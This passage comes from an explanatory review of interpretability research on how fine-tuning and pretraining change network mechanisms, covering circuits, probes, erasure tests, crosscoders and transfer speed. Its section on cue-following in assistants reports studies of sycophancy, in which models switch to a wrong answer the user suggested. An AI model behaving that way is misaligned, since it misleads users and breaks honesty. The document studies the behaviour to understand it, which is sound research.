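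The researchers also found signs of circuit reuse. One task combined two operations, as in (61 − 45) × 45, and the original model got less than 1% of these problems right. They merged the circuits for the separate operations and compared the result with the circuit for the combined task. The two shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges. The separate circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51 of their top 100, so many of the important edges seem to serve arithmetic in general.

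### Can starting ability explain the disagreement?

Starting ability could explain why the two studies found different results. Llama-7B already named the right object in 66% of the box problems, so it could improve by strengthening an existing circuit. A model that gets 10% of its sums right has much less to strengthen. The counting experiments fit this explanation, because networks that had often counted b in pretraining built on that ability, while those that had rarely done so learned the shortcut.

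But the studies also differ in the tasks they tested and in what they counted. Wang and colleagues tested the task they had fine-tuned on, while Prakash and colleagues tested one that fine-tuning had not targeted. The circuit Prakash and colleagues studied grew from 72 heads to 175, which is a large change, and they might also have reported extensive rewiring if they had counted edges.

Starting ability alone does not easily explain Lin's experiment. GPT-2 had never seen the decision task, yet the fine-tuned model relied on heads that appear to have kept their general role in language. The results of all three studies are compatible if fine-tuning keeps most components but changes the connections between them more when the model starts out worse. Testing this would require one model, one way of finding circuits, and tasks that differ mainly in starting accuracy. The addition tasks are good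 candidates because starting accuracy falls from 46.9% to 9.9% as the numbers get larger.

New edges don't necessarily mean a new algorithm, either. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the pretraining of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. They did not study fine-tuning, but they used the same kind of edge scores as Wang and colleagues, so their results are a reason not to assume that a change in edges is a change of algorithm.

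Two studies from 2026 show that further training can nevertheless change a circuit's importance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked the circuit for the "John and Mary" task in the billion-weight model OLMo-2-1B. Through most of pretraining, the circuit scored 50% to 70% on a measure of how necessary it was for the task. After a final stage on about 51 billion tokens of selected text, it scored 9% to 13%. This stage was general training, much longer and broader than fine-tuning on one task.

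*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to 100% accuracy on four tasks and tested how well different methods could predict the final circuit. Methods that located the circuit in the starting model were less accurate than one designed to anticipate how fine-tuning would change it. The starting circuit therefore predicts the final one only imperfectly, even in a model about as large as Llama-7B.

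### Misleading cues that survive fine-tuning

If fine-tuning leaves old mechanisms in place, it can also leave bad ones. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* tested this in image classifiers. The researchers added a 3 × 3 pixel box to many of the training photographs in CIFAR-10. The position of the box indicated the class, so a network could classify those images without using the object. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 photographs without boxes, to try to make them rely on the objects instead. The source task was no richer than the target, since both used the same ten labels, but the experiment shows what happens to a mechanism that the target task doesn't need.

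The table gives results for networks that had the box in 60% of their original training images. For the last column, the researchers replaced the photograph but kept the box, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the box. A network that ignores the box should score about 10% there.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in the right position | Box in a random position | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
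| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Modified method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

On photographs without boxes, the ordinary fine-tuned networks appear to have learned the intended task. But when a box is present, they mostly follow it. This is probably because the units that detect the box stay largely inactive on clean photographs, so they contribute little to any error and their weights hardly change.

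When the weights of two networks are mixed in varying proportions, the mixtures sometimes all perform well, but sometimes the nearly even ones perform badly. The researchers found that when mixtures of an original network and its fine-tuned version performed badly, the two networks responded differently to changes in the images. The modified method therefore adds a term to the loss that lowers the performance of mixtures of the old and new weights. A second term brings each class's average activations on images with the box closer to its average activations on images without it.

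This nearly eliminated reliance on the box in CIFAR-10, but it worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the cue combined a box's colour and position. After the modified method was applied, networks trained with the cue in 90% of their images still followed it in 46% of answers when the photograph was replaced. The method also requires images that contain the cue, so developers have to know what the cue is.

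Ordinary fine-tuning changed the mechanism in two cases. In the first, the learning rate was high, which can also destroy the useful features from pretraining. In the second, every original training image had contained a correct cue, so the network had learned to ignore the photographs.

### Cue-following in assistants

Language models follow misleading cues too. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, a model that would otherwise answer correctly may switch to B. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. One explanation is that models learn this tendency when developers train them to be helpful assistants.

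Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether the mechanism comes from assistant training or already exists before it. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four kinds of cue, including a stated opinion and an earlier wrong answer falsely attributed to the model. They then restored the outputs of selected attention heads to their values without the cue. In the assistant versions of three models with seven to nine billion weights, restoring eight selected heads reversed 69% to 92% of cue-induced switches to a wrong answer. Restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

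To test whether assistant training had changed these heads, Gupta and colleagues copied some of the heads' weights from the original pretrained model into the assistant. The assistant still followed cues about as often as before. This rules out only that those particular weights explain the difference between the two models, because the copied heads still received input from the assistant's other layers. Most of the pretrained models also followed cues when given the questions as plain text. They had seemed less susceptible in the chat format mainly because they rarely answered correctly there, so cues had few correct answers to change.

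The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue. In the chat format, it then followed such cues at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Restoring the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of its switches. Even without fine-tuning, placing eight turns of unrelated conversation before the question raised how often the pretrained model followed cues from 22% to 69%, on questions where an assistant version had followed them. These results favour the view that fine-tuning reuses an existing mechanism for following cues, since 200 unrelated examples are unlikely to have built a new one.

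Later training can still strengthen an inherited mechanism. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Cues had a larger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 tests. In two models, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions. For stated opinions, the swap moved each version's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

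*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also concludes that assistant training does not create the mechanism from scratch. The ten heads in earlier layers with the strongest effect in the assistant had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 in the pretrained model. Choosing the strongest heads in one model tends to exaggerate the difference, because some rank highly by chance. Across all the early heads, the increase was only about a third.

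Assistant training is broader than a single narrow task, but these studies extend the evidence to larger and more recent models. Gupta and colleagues patched individual heads in models as large as Qwen-2.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights, twice as many as Llama-7B. Its cue-following was spread over more heads than in the smaller models, so a small circuit may be harder to find as models grow. They also studied a model with 70 billion weights, but compared only the answers it gave before and after reinforcement learning. Its susceptibility did not change, but the training had altered its weights 45 times less than those of the eight-billion-weight version, so the result is weak evidence about how such training affects mechanisms at that size.

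## What explanation methods can and cannot show about the difference

Two networks that learn the same task from different random weights usually differ internally, even if their training is otherwise identical. An experimenter who compares a transferred model with one trained from scratch will therefore almost always find some difference. It is harder to show that the source task caused the difference and that the network uses it.

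### Reading digits from an odd-or-even network

A higher probe score in the transferred model shows that a quantity is easier to read from its activations than from the other model's. The source task may not be the cause of this difference, because Kleinman and colleagues found that a small learning rate can also preserve such information. As in the Domineering experiment, the score also doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

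Erasing what the probe reads is a more direct test. Suppose a network first learned to name digits and then to report only whether they are odd or even, and a probe on one of its layers can still name 92% of the digits. (The figures in this example are invented.) The experimenter has to erase only the differences among the five odd digits and among the five even ones. Erasing everything about the digit would prove nothing, because the digit determines the answer and any network's accuracy would drop to 50%.

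To do this, the experimenter averages the layer's activations for each digit. The differences among five averages span at most four directions, so there are eight directions to remove:

h′ = h − Σ ((h − m)·uᵢ) uᵢ, for i = 1 to 8,

where h is the list of activations for one image, m is the average of h over all images, and u₁ to u₈ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover these differences. Afterwards, the average 3 and the average 5 are identical, but odd digits can still differ from even ones. The table gives two possible outcomes.

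| Invented figures | Digit information left over | Digit information in use |
|---|---|---|
| Digits named by a probe before erasing | 92% | 92% |
| Digits named by a new probe after erasing | 20% | 20% |
| Odd-or-even accuracy before erasing | 98% | 98% |
| Odd-or-even accuracy after erasing | 98% | 71% |
| Odd-or-even accuracy after removing eight other directions | 98% | 97% |

In both cases, the probe's accuracy drops to what it would get by guessing among five digits. If odd-or-even accuracy stays at 98%, the information was left over and the later layers weren't using it, whereas a fall to 71% means they relied on it. Running the same test on the model trained from scratch would show whether that reliance came from the source task.

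The last row checks that removing eight arbitrary directions doesn't do similar damage. The choice of control directions matters because, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* points out, a random direction may have little effect if later layers barely respond to it. That paper instead used differences between pairs of activations the model had produced. For digits, these could be differences between the activations for two images of the same digit that vary in slant or thickness.

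Both outcomes should be interpreted with caution. If the difference between the average odd digit and the average even digit lies partly along the removed directions, erasing them also weakens the answer itself. The experimenter can check how much of that difference remains after the erasure.

Unchanged accuracy, on the other hand, shows only that the later layers don't need to distinguish a 3 from a 5. Suppose ten units each detect one digit, and the next layer adds up the five units for odd digits. Erasing the information that distinguishes the odd digits turns a clear 3 into a weak mixture of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the sum is the same. Accuracy would not change, even though the network identifies the digit and then looks up whether it is odd. Disabling the unit for 9 would reveal this, because the network would then fail mainly on 9s.

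### Attribution, similarity and feature dictionaries

Attribution methods based on pixel gradients cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways, because a gradient depends only on how the output changes with the input. For example, a network that doubles a number and then adds 2 computes the same function as one that adds 1 and then doubles, so both have a gradient of 2 everywhere. If the gradients differ, the two networks must respond differently to some small changes in the image. But the cause may be trivial, since doubling all of a network's final scores doubles their gradients without changing any answer.

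Attributing a network's output to its internal components can distinguish networks that compute the same function. However, the result depends on the altered input the experimenter chooses for comparison and on the cutoff for including a component, as in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic circuits.

Measures of representational similarity compare whole layers, including information that the networks don't use. Two networks may seem alike because stroke thickness dominates the activations of both, even if only one distinguishes digits. They may also seem different because one retains breed information from pretraining, even if both use ear shape to tell dogs from cats. A low similarity score therefore proves that the networks' representations differ, but not that they solve the task differently. The score also means little without a baseline from two models trained from scratch with different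 random initial weights.

A feature dictionary breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. To build one, researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a large learned set. A crosscoder learns one such set for two networks at once, so researchers can look for features that only one of them has. A feature for the digit 3 that appeared only in the transferred model would be a good candidate for something inherited from the source task.

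Crosscoder training usually penalizes active features, so a feature that is only weaker in one network may disappear from that network's half of the dictionary and look unique to the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* notes that later work identified methodological problems with crosscoders and improved the method. Dictionaries can also differ between training runs on the same network, so the experimenter needs to check that a feature reappears in other runs. Like a probe, a dictionary shows that a feature is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

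### Many circuits in one network

Ablation and patching can show what a network depends on because they are interventions. If disabling one head ruins the transferred model's answers, but disabling any single head has little effect on the model trained from scratch, the model trained from scratch may divide the same work among several heads. Lin's GPT-2 experiment also left this possibility open.

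Patching between models is possible when one is a fine-tuned version of the other, as with Llama-7B and Goat, because they encode information in nearly the same way. A model trained from scratch has its own encoding, so patching its activations into the transferred model would probably just disrupt it. In that case, the experimenter has to patch within each network and compare the results.

Even careful interventions may not lead to a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every subset of its units and connections and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as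 a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if patching in their activations from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

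Some of these rival explanations differ only in cases that never arise. In another XOR network, two interpretations of the same circuit disagree about the last gate only when both of its inputs are 0, a combination the circuit never produces. Other explanations differ more, because they place the computation in different units.

Finding different circuits in two networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks work differently. An experimenter who twice picked one of the 85 circuits at random from the same network would get two different circuits about 99% of the time. A fairer comparison would test whether each proposed algorithm fits both networks.

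When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the rest of that network, and nobody has made such a count in a large language model.

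Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, but did not change significantly beyond that. The researchers had expected networks with more to compute to use their units more efficiently.

Computing several gates is usually more informative, in the strict sense, than computing one of them, because the answers include the answer for that gate. Pretraining on a richer task might therefore reduce the number of possible explanations for a network. But these networks learned all their gates together, without later fine-tuning on a single gate, so the reduction might not persist after fine-tuning on a narrower task.

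### Traces of the latest training

If two models share an encoding, researchers can also subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did this with 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The fine-tuning data included false facts, risky financial advice and a word-guessing game. The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

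They then used the model itself to translate these average differences into words. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". At the most revealing token, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding the average difference to a model's activations also made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

The researchers gave these results to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. With five test prompts, it identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

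These traces may largely reflect overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time, even while it reads about something else. To test this, the researchers reset the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference to the original model's values:

h′ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned),

where P keeps only the part of the activations along that direction and I − P keeps everything else. In all three models they tested, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning texts. In two of them, it lowered the loss on unrelated text, so the trace had made those models worse at ordinary prediction. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in fine-tuning that resetting other directions also did damage.

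Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even with only one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average score never exceeded 2 out of 5, the score for identifying roughly the right topic. But mixing also made the models, especially the Llama model, learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

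For a transferred model, a trace like this shows the topic of the target task, but it doesn't show what remains from the source task or identify a new mechanism. The researchers found little or no trace after broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into an assistant, even though such training changes behaviour a great deal. A strong trace may therefore reflect how uniform the target data were rather than how much the network's mechanisms changed.

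### Orbits, forces and board games

The methods described so far examine a network after training. Researchers can also train it further on new tasks and see what it learns from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that this addresses a weakness of probes. When a probe can read several quantities from a network, it can't show which one the network uses. If the network has organised what it learned around the laws of motion, for example, it should rely on them when it generalises from a small amount of new data.

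They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, in which it had to predict the next position of each planet. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Predicting positions is more informative than predicting forces only in the loose sense, since knowing where a planet will be next is not by itself enough to calculate the force.

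The model trained on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, so the fine-tuning data contained enough information.

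A similar experiment with the board game Othello included networks without pretraining. The source task was to predict the next move in millions of games. Vafa and colleagues then gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a small sample. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. The scores in the table are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

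| Network | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Simple recurrent network without pretraining | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Simple recurrent network with pretraining | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Pretraining helped the recurrent network on the first measure, but it didn't help the transformer on either. Vafa and colleagues found that pretrained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This fits the source task, which rewards identifying the legal moves but does little to reward distinguishing boards that share them. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

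Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer a different explanation for the orbit result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate token. The tokens start with random embeddings, which contain no information about which intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues probed the trained embeddings and found that the best linear direction explained only 86% of the variation in position. A network that represents positions inaccurately can't calculate distances well, or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

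They then trained transformers on simpler data, with one planet per system and ordinary numbers in place of tokens. The result depended on how many past positions the network was given. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered 99.8% of the variation in the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit and about 90% of the variation in the force. With only two positions, it recovered about 90% for the shape and 99.9% for the force. The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

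A network can learn orbits without Newton's law and still have found a real regularity, because Kepler described the same orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which can't show that the networks used the quantities the probes detected. The force on a planet is roughly proportional to its next position, minus twice its current position, plus its previous one. A linear probe can therefore recover each component of the force from any network that represents these three positions accurately, whether or not the network calculates a force.

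### How quickly a network learns something else

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) propose identifying a network's algorithm by how quickly it learns new tasks (*Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, a vision-science conference presentation). They expect a network to learn a new task faster if the task requires fewer changes to the algorithm it already uses. A longer paper, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tests the proposal on 100 small networks that had learned to turn x into 2x + 2.

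Such a network might compute 2x + 2 by doubling x and adding 2, or by adding 1 and doubling the result. To compute 4x + 2 instead, the first algorithm only needs its multiplier changed to 4, while the second needs two changes, because 4x + 2 = 4(x + 0.5). Computing 4x + 4 = 4(x + 1) takes two changes to the first algorithm and one to the second. The researchers fine-tuned each network on six pairs of new tasks like these and assigned it an algorithm if at least five pairs indicated the same one.

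They assigned "double, then add" to 13 networks and "add, then double" to 54, leaving 33 unassigned. If a coin toss had decided each pair, only about 22 networks would have been assigned, so the networks did differ in what they learned quickly. Other methods did not detect this difference. A probe could read both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every layer in all the networks, because each is a simple function of the input. Measures of representational similarity didn't separate the two groups.

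In another experiment, closer to the question of fine and coarse labels, the researchers trained 60 image classifiers to treat four shapes as two pairs, such as squares and circles together. A network could detect each shape separately or detect a pair jointly. Separate detectors should make a new pairing faster to learn. By this test, 24 networks had separate detectors and 29 had joint ones, but probes for the individual shapes showed no significant difference between the two groups.

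The same test would also work for the odd-or-even network. After the target task, the experimenter could train both the transferred model and the one trained from scratch to tell digits below 5 from the rest. If the transferred model still had usable digit detectors, it should learn the new grouping faster.

However, nobody knows which algorithm the 100 networks used, so the assignments can't be checked independently. The result also depends on how the network learns. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand that visibly doubles x and then adds 2. The speed test identified this algorithm under ordinary training, but it identified the other one when the learning rule also pulled the network's weights towards one another. They suggest that one could accept this and define a network's algorithm partly by how it learns, but then the test no longer measures the same thing as a circuit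 analysis.

Spare capacity can also affect learning speed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that had grokked modular addition then learned subtraction. Those whose addition circuit was concentrated in fewer neurons learned it more than twice as fast as those with a more distributed circuit. A concentrated network needed 652 passes through the data, while a distributed one needed 1,480. When the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network, it needed 1,204. About two-thirds of its advantage therefore came from neurons that contributed almost nothing to addition. An experimenter who measured only speed might have credited the circuit with the whole advantage.

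### Controls for a fair comparison

The 100 networks that learned 2x + 2 were trained the same way and differed only in their starting weights, yet two picked at random would be assigned opposite algorithms about one time in seven. Comparing one transferred model with one trained from scratch is therefore not enough to show that pretraining made a difference. If pretraining had no effect, every transferred model would still score above every model trained from scratch one time in 20 with three of each, as in the Domineering experiment, and one time in 252 with five of each.

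The two kinds of network should also be equally accurate, unlike those in the multiplication experiment. Equal accuracy on the usual test images may not be enough, as with the networks that followed a box added to photographs. The experimenter should also check that the networks make similar errors on unusual inputs.

An experimenter can match computation by training the baseline on the target task in both stages, as Hong and colleagues did. The networks may then differ in accuracy, because a transferred model often reaches a given accuracy sooner. One solution is to compare them twice, once at the same accuracy and once after the same total training.

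Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the source weights to test whether their size alone mattered, and measured the effect on accuracy. To study mechanisms, an experimenter should also probe and ablate the shuffled networks after they have learned the target task. If the shuffled networks develop the same circuit as the transferred model, they can't have inherited it from the source task.

The remaining control is a source task that is just as demanding but irrelevant to the target. For the odd-or-even network, this could be sorting the same images into ten groups by stroke thickness, with as many labels and training steps as naming the digits. Random labels would be a worse choice because pretraining on them can do harm, as it did on iNaturalist. If pretraining on stroke thickness produces the same differences from a network trained from scratch as pretraining on digits does, information about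 digits is not the cause.
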